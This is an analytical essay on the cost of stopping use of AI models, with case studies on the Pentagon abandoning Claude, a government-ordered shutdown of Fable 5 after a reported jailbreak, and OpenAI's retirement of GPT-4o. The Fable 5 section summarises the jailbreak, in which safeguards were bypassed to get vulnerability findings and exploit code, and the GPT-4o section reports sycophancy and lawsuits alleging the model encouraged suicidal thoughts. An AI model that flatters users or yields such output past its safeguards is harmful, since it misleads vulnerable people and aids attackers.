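In 2026 the American military faced D, the loss from stopping, when it had to give up an AI model it had come to rely on. The reason was a dispute between the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, and the AI company Anthropic over the terms for using its Claude models, not a defect in the model. On 27 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that the department would give up Claude within six months, but it took a little over seven.

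### The dispute and the order to stop

The fullest record is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin decided one of the lawsuits that followed. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two, arguing that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably and that existing law did not account for what AI makes possible in surveillance. According to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, replied that federal law and Pentagon policy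 already barred both uses. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over military operations.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either shut it out of defence work or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months. A little over an hour later, Hegseth ordered his department to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a legal label for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. He promised a "seamless transition" to another service within six months, which meant by 27 August.

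News reports date the designation to either 3 or 5 March. Hegseth made it on 3 March, according to Judge Lin's order and an order from the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic received the letter on 4 March, and the Pentagon announced the designation on 5 March, as Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reported.

Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, then sent a memo on removing Anthropic's products. (Judge Lin dates it to 5 March, but the copy CBS News described in *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* was dated 6 March.) Military units had 180 days, until the start of September, to remove the products from all their systems, including those for nuclear weapons and missile defence. Contractors had the same time to stop using them on Pentagon work.

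Only Davies could grant a unit an exemption to keep using Claude. She would consider one only for "mission-critical activities" with "no viable alternative", and the unit had to submit a plan for limiting the risk. Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, expected "a flurry of waiver requests", according to Financial Express' *Anthropic can still be used by Trump’s Pentagon*. He also thought most suppliers would struggle to certify that they had removed Anthropic from their whole supply chain.

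### Who could switch Claude off

One of the Pentagon's stated reasons for the designation was that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations", as Michael warned in a memo of 2 March. The military would have good reason to avoid Claude if Anthropic could do that. But Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that once it had supplied a model to the Pentagon or a contractor, it could not see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The government's lawyers later said their real concern was that Anthropic might tamper with a future version, although the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before using it.

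The Pentagon therefore held the switch itself, and it could probably have blocked access to Claude within days. Civilian agencies did so, as Judge Lin's order records:

| Organisation | Action | Time after 27 February |
|---|---|---|
| General Services Administration | Suspended all Anthropic models on the AI platform it runs for other agencies | Same day |
| Office of Personnel Management | Blocked access to Claude | Same day |
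| Department of Veterans Affairs | Suspended access | 4 days |
| Treasury | Removed the models from its systems | About a week |
| Pentagon | Confirmed that it had stopped using Anthropic's products | 220 days |

Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* reported that within about a week, ten start-ups with Pentagon work, all backed by the same investor, were already replacing Claude for defence uses.

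The comparison exaggerates the Pentagon's difficulty, because Trump had told the civilian agencies to stop using Claude at once but given the Pentagon six months, and people tend to use the time they have. The court record shows when agencies cut off access but contains little about what their staff could no longer do. On 2 March, three days after the president's order, the health department told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives".

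### Why the Pentagon was slow

Claude was the first AI model approved for classified military networks, according to a Reuters report in Military Times. Elon Musk's company xAI became the second approved supplier only in the week of Hegseth's announcement, so the Pentagon had hardly any fallback for its most sensitive work when he ordered the change.

To switch suppliers, the Pentagon had to certify the replacements. Before a model can run on a classified network, specialists have to test its security and behavior. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certification could take 12 to 18 months when a new system replaces an existing one. The Pentagon finished in about half that time. It may have hurried the process, or Saunders's figure may not apply to a new model added to an already approved system.

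Recertification adds to the cost of stopping because users must either go without the tool or keep using one they want to be rid of. Suppose that going without costs a military unit *L* a month, that keeping a suspect tool does an expected harm of *h* a month, and that certifying a replacement takes *T* months. The unit will choose whichever costs less, so it loses

*T* × min(*L*, *h*).

With *L* = 10, *h* = 3 and *T* = 12, the unit keeps the suspect tool and loses 36. If *h* were 25, it would stop using the tool at once and lose 120. Slower certification increases the loss from either choice but doesn't change which is better. Certifying a second model before anyone needs it would shorten *T*. Skipping the tests would be quicker, but they exist partly to catch the kind of tampering the Pentagon said it feared.

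By keeping Claude for months, the Pentagon acted as if *h* were smaller than *L*. This fits Judge Lin's conclusion that officials did not really expect sabotage. Or they could have feared sabotage but kept Claude because giving it up in wartime seemed worse.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran the day after Hegseth's announcement, starting the war. A source familiar with Claude's military uses told CBS News that the military mainly used it to sift through intelligence reports, find patterns and summarise the contents faster than a human analyst could. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, told CBS that the military was processing roughly a thousand potential targets a day, and that AI was doing analysis that used to take days. He was speaking of AI in general, but commanders who had come to expect that pace would be reluctant to interrupt any part of the system.

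That system included Maven, a platform from the software company Palantir that the Pentagon uses to organise intelligence such as satellite images and drone footage. Two people told Reuters that Maven used prompts and automated workflows that developers had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. One source said that Palantir would have to replace Claude with another model and rebuild parts of its software. Trade associations told Judge Lin's court that government contractors were having to re-engineer products that depended on Claude.

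Prompts written for one model may work badly with the next, so someone also has to check the results. Developers told Reuters they were frustrated at losing the agents they had built to search large amounts of data.

Other work went back to people. According to one official, staff were now doing by hand some of the searches that Claude had handled, using tools such as Microsoft Excel. So they still had a slow fallback for that task. The official called the change wasteful but said that staff were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this".

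A Pentagon technologist said some staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement of Claude because they were still using it to build new workflows, which would presumably need replacing too. An IT contractor said that Claude "is the best" and that xAI's model, Grok, often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. The chief information officer of another federal agency planned to delay, betting that Anthropic and the government would settle before the deadline.

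That was a reasonable bet, since anyone who removed Claude promptly might have had to put it back. Hegseth had called his decision final, but on 4 March, the day after he signed the designation, Michael e-mailed Anthropic to say "I think we are very close here". In April the company was discussing its new Mythos model with senior White House officials. An order to stop works badly when the people carrying it out expect a reversal.

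### From Claude to other models

In June, the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On 10 September, two weeks after Hegseth's deadline, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the move was complete and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he said everything in Maven had moved "months ago". He also said that the transition had "been great", that Maven's users liked the newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT much better than Claude, and that Grok was much faster than both.

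On 5 October the Pentagon told the BBC that it "has ceased the use of Anthropic products", according to the BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline, *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk* includes the same statement from a department spokesperson. The statement gave no date for the last use. Several people told the BBC that staff had been using Claude as recently as the week before, for research, analysis, intelligence gathering and operations against Iran. One of them said that Pentagon employees had used Anthropic's tools throughout the dispute, including the Mythos models. If so, the Pentagon started using new Anthropic products while it was trying to stop using the company's tools.

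The BBC's sources also described Claude as embedded in Maven, which is hard to reconcile with Michael's claim that Maven had moved off Claude months earlier. Both accounts could be partly right if the main work had moved but some older workflows had not. Some of the sources' information may have been out of date, since one described a demonstration from earlier in the year. Exemptions from Davies could explain some of the late use, but the BBC found no clear reason for the delay.

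Documents and official statements confirm the orders, the deadline and the announcement that use had ended. Unnamed sources are the basis for much of the rest, including the return to Excel, the foot-dragging, the preference for Claude and its use until the last week. They include current and former officials, who were well placed to know, and contractors, some of whom may have lost work when the Pentagon dropped Claude. Michael had strong reason to present the move as a success. The Reuters and BBC accounts support each other on Maven and on Claude's use in Iran, although some of the same people may have spoken to both.

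Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at CSET, told the BBC under her own name that the delay showed such systems are "not just plug and play" and can be painful to remove once they are integrated. Her explanation is sensible, but she inferred it from the delay and did not claim to have seen the removal herself.

### The lawsuits

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so the company had to sue in two courts. In March Judge Lin suspended the directives and the designation challenged in her court, but the Pentagon could still move to other suppliers. On 27 August, the day the six months ran out, she ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, and that the company should have had a chance to respond first.

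The D.C. Circuit heard the challenge under the other law. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court refused in April to suspend that designation because it did not want to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one, so the Pentagon can continue to exclude Claude.

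On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case.

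The litigation may have contributed to the delay. In Breaking Defense, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI noted that lawyers could read Judge Lin's March ruling either as covering the second designation or as leaving it in force. For several months it was therefore unclear how much of the original order still applied, which gave reluctant staff a reason to wait. The ruling did not require the Pentagon to keep using Claude.

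### A stop on the user's own terms

The Pentagon had advantages that few users would have. It chose when to stop and how long to take, while customers had no such choice when an export-control order shut off another Claude model in June. It could also put heavy pressure on its supplier. Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help during the phase-out, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. An ordinary company leaving a supplier would have to rely on its contract and the supplier's goodwill.

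Even so, the Pentagon finished 39 days after Hegseth's deadline. A delay like that may not matter much in a contract dispute. But if engineers had found a dangerous defect in Claude in the first week of the war, the Pentagon would have had to choose between using a model it knew was faulty and suddenly losing a tool its analysts relied on. A phase-out, which resembles a category 1 stop, does not replace the ability to stop immediately.

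Michael drew a similar lesson, telling reporters in September that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because that model might have fallen behind its competitors. He wanted the Pentagon to have several. With more than one model already certified and in use, the Pentagon should be able to change suppliers much faster next time, provided that developers don't tie their workflows too closely to one of them.

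Having several models would not help the Pentagon work without AI, and it was not trying to. In the same month, an official told Vincent that people on the official's own team had to run every piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in. The rule was meant to make them learn a new skill. They can still do the work themselves first, but people in a hurry probably won't.

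## Claude Fable 5: a government order switches off a model for everyone

On 12 June 2026, while the Pentagon was taking seven months to stop using Claude, the American government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two newer Claude models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign nationals, so it switched both models off for everyone in a single evening.

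### Three days from launch to shutdown

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they were the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong protections against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer protections and went only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, a programme in which organisations look for and repair weaknesses in important software.

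*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) traces the order to a phone call. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic, and on Thursday 11 June its chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. At least five other companies contacted officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

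Accounts of that Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 pm, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and would not explain the threat. According to Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), the White House adviser David Sacks wrote that Amodei had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source close to the company denied that it had refused to resolve the issue.

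The Commerce Department's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. From then on, the company needed a licence to let any foreign national use either model, inside or outside the United States. Both models were offline by about 10 pm, less than five hours after the letter arrived, or nine after the phone call. The shutdown could be this quick because customers had only accounts, not copies of the models, and didn't need to do anything themselves.

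### The missing narrow switch

The Commerce Department had not asked for a global shutdown. Under the "deemed export" rule, American law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. The order applied this rule to the use of an AI model, so it treated a Canadian programmer in Seattle the same as one in Toronto. It even covered Anthropic's foreign employees.

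Blocking foreign internet addresses would have missed the foreign programmer in Seattle and cut off Americans on holiday abroad. Checking passports would not have been enough either, because the legal definition excludes foreigners who are lawful residents of the United States, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes. Many people also reach a model through their employer's software, so the supplier sees only the company's account.

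Even a fairly good check would have left Anthropic in breach of the order. Suppose that a model has 100 million users, of whom 70 million are foreign nationals, and that a check classifies 99% of people correctly. It would still let through

0.01 × 70 million = 700,000 foreign nationals,

and would wrongly block 300,000 of the other 30 million users. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had warned of criminal and civil penalties for non-compliance, according to Herrera and Nolan. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. The only switch that was certain to comply was the one that stopped everybody.

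A narrower switch was possible for Mythos 5, which had few users. In a second letter on 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic restore the model to organisations on an attached list and their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). A supplier can check whether an organisation is on a list much more easily than it can check the legal status of millions of users. But a list blocks everyone who isn't on it, so it would be a poor fit for a product meant for the general public.

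Anthropic could build a precise switch for Fable 5 by making every user prove who they are. Users would lose some privacy, and officials might order shutdowns more readily if they could cut off one foreign country without inconveniencing any voters. This shutdown hit Americans too, which caused political trouble for the government that ordered it, and an American company soon sued.

### Was Fable 5 dangerous enough to stop?

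In his letter, Lutnick said the reason was the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). A couple of weeks earlier, officials had threatened Anthropic with export controls after learning that a foreign organisation they linked to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. Anthropic revoked that access, a source close to the company told Axios.

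Amazon's report gave them a more immediate worry. Its researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that the researchers had essentially asked the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic later ran the same tasks on other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. Katie Moussouris, a security expert to whom Anthropic had shown the report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the questions that people defending their own systems normally ask.

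If that is right, the shutdown prevented very little. Switching off one product stops only the harm that people can't do as easily with the products that remain. An attacker who lost Fable 5 on Friday night could have used Opus 4.8 for the same purpose on Saturday. Anthropic had much to gain from this result and ran the tests itself, but anybody with Amazon's report could repeat them.

The government's better argument was that Fable 5, unlike the older models, had the abilities of Mythos 5 behind its safeguards. If researchers could get a little way past those safeguards within days, someone else might soon get much further. Anthropic itself thought people would probably eventually find "universal" jailbreaks, which unlock a wide range of abilities. Hardly anyone depended on Fable 5 yet, so D was low, and a pause of a few days might have been sensible even though the reported jailbreak looks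 minor in hindsight.

That argument gets weaker as the days pass, because the pause is supposed to allow time for checking, and comparing the model with others was not an enormous task. If officials applied the argument consistently, it would also justify pausing any model, because no supplier can promise that nobody will ever find a worse jailbreak. Anthropic warned that such a standard would essentially halt new model releases by every leading company.

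### The terms of the return

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew all the controls on both models, Fox Business reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Users worldwide regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations at first, while Anthropic and the government discussed access for the other partners. According to the aicentral newsletter article *Reauthorized*, the talks had changed from a political confrontation to a technical review after Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown replaced Amodei as lead negotiator.

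Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Opus 4.8 answers the blocked requests. Users therefore got back a slightly more restricted product.

The company also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, tell it quickly about serious jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. It began drafting a common scale for the seriousness of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily people can find it. Agreement on the first measure alone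 would have settled much of the argument in June. None of the company's promises limits what the government may do the next time it is alarmed.

### What users lost

Anthropic's other models kept running, so Fable 5's users could fall back on Opus 4.8, which many had presumably been using the week before. Some companies had more work to do. The National Law Review advised them to look for every internal tool and customer service that called either model, since software that automatically adopts the newest version could have switched to Fable 5 without anyone deciding that it should. They also needed to check that the replacement met their own testing rules and their promises to customers.

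Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes legal software, sued the government over the shutdown on 23 June. Its developers, who are in Canada, had lost access to the model (Business Today, 2026). In its complaint, the company described Fable 5 as "integral" to building and running its platform (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5*, 2026) and called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" (The Next Web, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*, 2026).

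Legion made these claims because it wanted a court to lift the order, and American courts generally expect a party seeking this to show irreparable harm. It's hard to see how a model could become integral to a company in three days, unless the company had planned its product around the release. Legion also argued that it could never regain the ground it was losing to competitors. But they had lost Fable 5 too, so they gained on Legion only to the extent that they had relied on something else.

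Nobody seems to have published a measurement of the disruption, such as the number of failed requests, the hours of work lost or the share of customers who moved to a rival. Anthropic wrote that the model was deployed to "hundreds of millions of people", but that doesn't show how many of them had come to need it. The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5, but Nolan's report of his remarks gives no figures. Even careful researchers would have struggled to measure the disruption, because they would have had only three days of use as a baseline.

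By the earlier definition of D, users were probably only a little worse off than if they had never tried Fable 5, because they had lost a better tool but had not yet lost the skills or software they used before it. Glasswing partners may have lost more. Axios reported that the shutdown had stunted the cyber capabilities of American allies, though again without measurements. The case is therefore weak evidence of how badly people would cope if the same order applied to a model they had built their work around for two years.

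### Britain, Europe and somebody else's switch

Customers could stop using Fable 5 whenever they liked, but they had no way to keep it available. Anthropic could switch it off for everyone, and the Commerce Department decided when Anthropic had to do so.

This alarmed politicians in countries whose AI comes mostly from American companies. Nolan reported that the former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and said that others can unplug infrastructure they control. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, called the episode a "wake-up call". In Britain, the former security minister Tom Tugendhat said that sovereignty was now more about "code than cannons". All three were arguing for some form of digital sovereignty, meaning a country's control over the technology it relies on. For AI, this would include the models, the data and the computers that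 run them.

Moving the computers to Britain achieves little on its own because, as British lawyers writing in Mondaq pointed out, a supplier can connect to a data centre there and shut down its service. To be safe from an American order, a country would need a model that no American company could withdraw, which would be very expensive for the most capable models. Even then, a national model would only change which government could order the shutdown. That might reassure a British minister more than a British company that fears its own government.

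Philip Pettit's account of freedom gives the worry a more general form. He holds that people are unfree if somebody else could interfere with them at will, and in *Republicanism* (1997) he called the capacity for such arbitrary interference "domination". Power is arbitrary in this sense if its holder doesn't have to respect the interests or opinions of the people it affects. Pettit later argued that interference does not dominate people if they share control over it. The order's withdrawal on 30 June would not reassure him much. Lutnick had written four days earlier that he could change the list of permitted organisations "at any time", and users who got their model back because an official changed his mind could lose it again if he changed it back.

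Critics such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer think that only the probability of interference matters, so people are hardly less free if there is hardly any chance that a government will cut them off. The two views recommend different precautions. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of an order that would cost a firm $1 million. The expected loss is $10,000 a year, and on the critics' view the firm should worry about little more than that. Pettit would still want rules that bind whoever can give the order, even if they never expect to give one.

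Domination also comes in degrees. Users of Fable 5 could easily leave, so the order gave the government little power over them. A hospital in Manchester that could no longer work without an American model would be far worse off. Its patients can't vote in American elections, and it would have less say over American policy than Legion, which could at least go to court in its own country.

### Was the power really unchecked?

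An American official would answer that Commerce acted under a statute, so its power was not arbitrary. The order was an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter relied on a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies and on a rule about exports that might reach foreign military intelligence.

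Both rules fitted the order awkwardly. The military-intelligence rule concerns particular countries, but the order applied to every foreign national, which Mayer Brown calls "without precedent". It was also unclear whether using a model counts as an export, since Commerce had said in three earlier opinions that using software on a distant server does not. As Harvard Law Review explains, people who send Fable 5 a question see only its answer, not the numbers that make up the model. Commerce might reply that rivals can train their own models on enough of those answers. But the deemed-export rule does not cover the version of a program that computers run, even though people can, with difficulty, reconstruct the source code from it.

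In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), members of Congress asked whether Commerce had followed the consultation and public notice process that the statute requires. At a hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, said that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that an "is informed" letter did not need such a review, S&P Global (2026) reported. He denied that the order had rested on a phone call and said that the government had assessed the risk itself. He said the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation makes such assessments. But Anthropic says that researchers from the same centre found both its old and its new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

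Governments have good reasons to act quickly and privately in an emergency. For example, a public consultation on a working jailbreak would advertise it. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein objected less to the government having this power than to its use in a "standardless export letter based on contested technical facts". Amodei, too, had argued that the government should be able to block dangerous models, with protections against arbitrary decisions. Hoefer (2026) warned in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that, without a published standard, a series of one-off orders can become a set of rules that nobody debated.

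### Ways to be less exposed

A second supplier helps only if the same government can't switch it off too. On the day Lutnick partly relaxed the order, OpenAI said it was limiting its new GPT-5.6 Sol to government-approved customers at the administration's request, according to AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). A firm with contracts at both companies would have had neither company's newest model. Older models were a better fallback that month, and Mondaq suggests using them where they are good enough, because governments are less likely to worry about them.

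Contracts give buyers only limited protection against a shutdown like this. Mondaq quotes Anthropic's standard terms, which let the company suspend a service that the law prohibits and exclude liability for the consequences. A large customer might negotiate compensation, which would shift some of the loss to the supplier, but no contract can oblige a company to break an export order.

Another way out is to download a model and run it on one's own computers. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises businesses to consider open models that they can own, or else to avoid the newest models. Local models reduce domination because neither the US government nor the model's maker can remotely switch off a copy on a server in Lyon, for example. But this also means that the maker can't switch it off if the model turns out to have a dangerous defect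 or the user turns out to be a forger.

Legal review would keep the switch but limit how its holder could use it. Ordinary litigation was too slow to do much in June, since Legion sued eleven days after the shutdown and Commerce withdrew the controls a week after that. A better rule might let officials stop a model immediately but make the order lapse after, say, 72 hours unless they persuade a judge that the danger is real and that no narrower order would do. For Fable 5, that deadline would have fallen on the evening of Monday 15 June, the day Anthropic's engineers met with the Commerce Department. Foreign users would benefit from the hearing even if they had no right to speak, because the government would have to justify the order to a judge who could reject it.

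## GPT-4o: users make a company bring a model back

Users of Fable 5 had no quick way to make the American government change its mind, but ten months earlier users of GPT-4o had persuaded OpenAI to reverse a decision in about a day. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from its chatbot, ChatGPT, on 7 August 2025, and users protested so strongly that it soon gave the model back to paying customers. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good in February 2026, and users protested again.

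### From removal to retirement

GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when GPT-5 replaced it, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). The programmer Simon Willison (2025) noted that there was no transition period. Once an account received GPT-5, it lost the older models, and old conversations opened in GPT-5. Organisations on the Enterprise plan and developers using the API kept the older models for the time being, according to VentureBeat's *ChatGPT users dismayed as OpenAI pulls popular models GPT-4o, o3 and more*.

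On 8 August OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o. In a post that Willison quoted, he wrote that OpenAI would watch how much they used it before deciding how long to keep it. Four days later OpenAI restored the model for all paying users, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*. People on the free plan did not get it back.

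On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) gave users 15 days' notice that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred its conversational style and warmth. It added that it had since given the newer models more personality, and that "only 0.1% of users" still chose GPT-4o each day.

That was still a lot of people. ChatGPT had more than 700 million users in August 2025, according to Storyboard18's *'We hear you'* (2025), and about 800 million a week by that autumn. On the later figure,

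0.001 × 800 million = 800,000 people.

This is only a rough estimate, because OpenAI didn't say which total it had used. If it meant 0.1% of the people who open ChatGPT on a given day, the number was smaller. But somebody who talked to GPT-4o only at weekends would be missing from most days' counts. The percentage also understates the model's popularity among paying customers, who were the only people able to choose it. If one user in twenty paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of paying ones.

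### How attachment became pressure

OpenAI had a working off switch for GPT-4o. It could remove the model from any account, and no customer could prevent it. Keeping the model off was harder, because users who missed it pressed the company to bring it back.

Dissatisfied customers can leave or complain, which the economist Albert Hirschman called "exit" and "voice". Leaving was a poor option for users who wanted GPT-4o, because it ran only with OpenAI's permission and a rival's chatbot would be another replacement. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, argues that this is why users turned to public protest. It didn't take many of them, at least on the social network X, where Lai found that only 381 accounts posted in English with the hashtag #keep4o in the first nine days.

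Bringing the model back was technically easy because OpenAI was still running it for developers and large organisations. If the company had deleted GPT-4o on launch day, protests could not have brought it back.

The second protest was more organised but achieved less. A petition gathered more than 20,000 signatures, according to National Herald's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o, sparking backlash from devoted users*, and users in China wrote to OpenAI's investors, including Microsoft and SoftBank. But by then the company had much less to lose. If all 800,000 remaining users had been paying $20 a month and every one had cancelled, OpenAI would have lost $16 million a month, which it could afford. In August, by contrast, it had taken the model from nearly everybody at once and couldn't know how many would leave.

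Oliver Sourbut had warned of this kind of attachment in 2023, but its strength seems to have surprised Altman. In a post reproduced in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's Sam Altman brings back GPT-4o and boosts GPT-5 limits*, he wrote that people's attachment to particular AI models felt different from, and stronger than, their attachment to earlier technology.

### Missing a companion and missing a tool

Lai collected 1,482 posts from 6 to 14 August 2025, and two researchers read and coded all of them. Of these, 192 (about 13%) expressed reliance on GPT-4o for work or other tasks, and 402 (27%) expressed attachment to it as a companion. Both appeared in 93 posts (6.3%), which is nearly half of the posts expressing reliance and less than a quarter of those expressing attachment.

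One user who ran a creative business called losing the model without notice "a huge blow". Someone in that position can test GPT-5 on old jobs, rewrite the instructions and perhaps try a competitor. A notice period gives them time to do this, and the loss is temporary if the new model does the work well enough.

Attachment to a model's manner is harder to satisfy. Another user had named the chatbot Rui and wrote that without GPT-4o "he's not Rui". This is a strong form of dependence on a product, since even a more capable model from the same company would not replace it. Jaime Banks found more flexibility among users of Soulmate, a companion app that shut down in 2023. As Lai recounts, some tried to recreate their companion on another service, but others thought of it as bound to the app and grieved as if it had died.

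The distinction isn't always clear. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which compares Japanese and English comments on the change, cites a Japanese user who had cried all morning over a lost friend and an English speaker who complained that GPT-5 reasoned badly and contradicted itself. Both wanted to be able to choose the earlier model. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests interpreting the protest as grief rather than a rational assessment of lost capability. That seems too simple, because a person can grieve for a model and also be right that its successor writes worse stories.

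Wu's much larger study covers 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% appealed to trust or a continuing relationship, 31% to its style or the quality of its answers, and 28% to the lack of an equivalent replacement. Only 11% mentioned practical support or a shared history of working together. (A post could give two reasons.) Of the posts that were clear enough to classify, just 2.3% were mainly about where to go next.

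Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of the model in dispute, to classify the posts. Checks on the classifications are incomplete; so far one person has independently recoded 200 posts, and only for the reasons. Both studies are also limited, as hashtag research usually is, to people who felt strongly enough to post. The accounts in Wu's study averaged nearly ten posts each. The studies leave out users who switched to GPT-5 without much regret and any who were miserable in private.

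Attachment still belongs in D, the cost of stopping. A user who grieves for GPT-4o is worse off than somebody who never tried it, even if both can still do everything they could do before. In this respect grief differs from the loss of skill, which the next section covers. Grief also tends to fade, while a lost skill stays lost until somebody relearns it, so a supplier should expect the pressure to be greatest in the first days. In Wu's counts, posts peaked around the February retirement and then slowly declined, which fits this pattern. For some people the grief lasts much longer. The campaign was still going in October, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI).

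### Reasons to want it gone

GPT-4o's warmth could become sycophancy, researchers' term for a tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong. OpenAI updated the model on 25 April 2025 and withdrew the update on 29 April because of "overly agreeable responses", according to its *Model Release Notes*. OpenAI could easily go back because the previous version was still available and hardly anyone could have come to depend on the new one in four days.

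In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from turning to his family. OpenAI denied responsibility for his death. Seven more lawsuits in November alleged that OpenAI had released the model too hastily and that it had contributed to suicides and delusions. Anyone who found the allegations credible had good reason to want GPT-4o withdrawn. But one user in Lai's study wrote that it had "saved me from anxiety and depression".

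Both could be right, because the same warmth could comfort one person and mislead another. And a protest shows how many people want to keep a model, which may be a bad guide to whether it does more good than harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 990 of every 1,000 regular users gain 1 each from a model and the other 10 lose 200 each. The total is

990 × 1 − 10 × 200 = −1,010,

so the model does harm overall although 99% of its users are better off with it. If the unlucky ten lost only 50 each, the total would be +490. Nobody seems to have measured the real figures for GPT-4o, and without them neither the petition nor the lawsuits can settle the matter.

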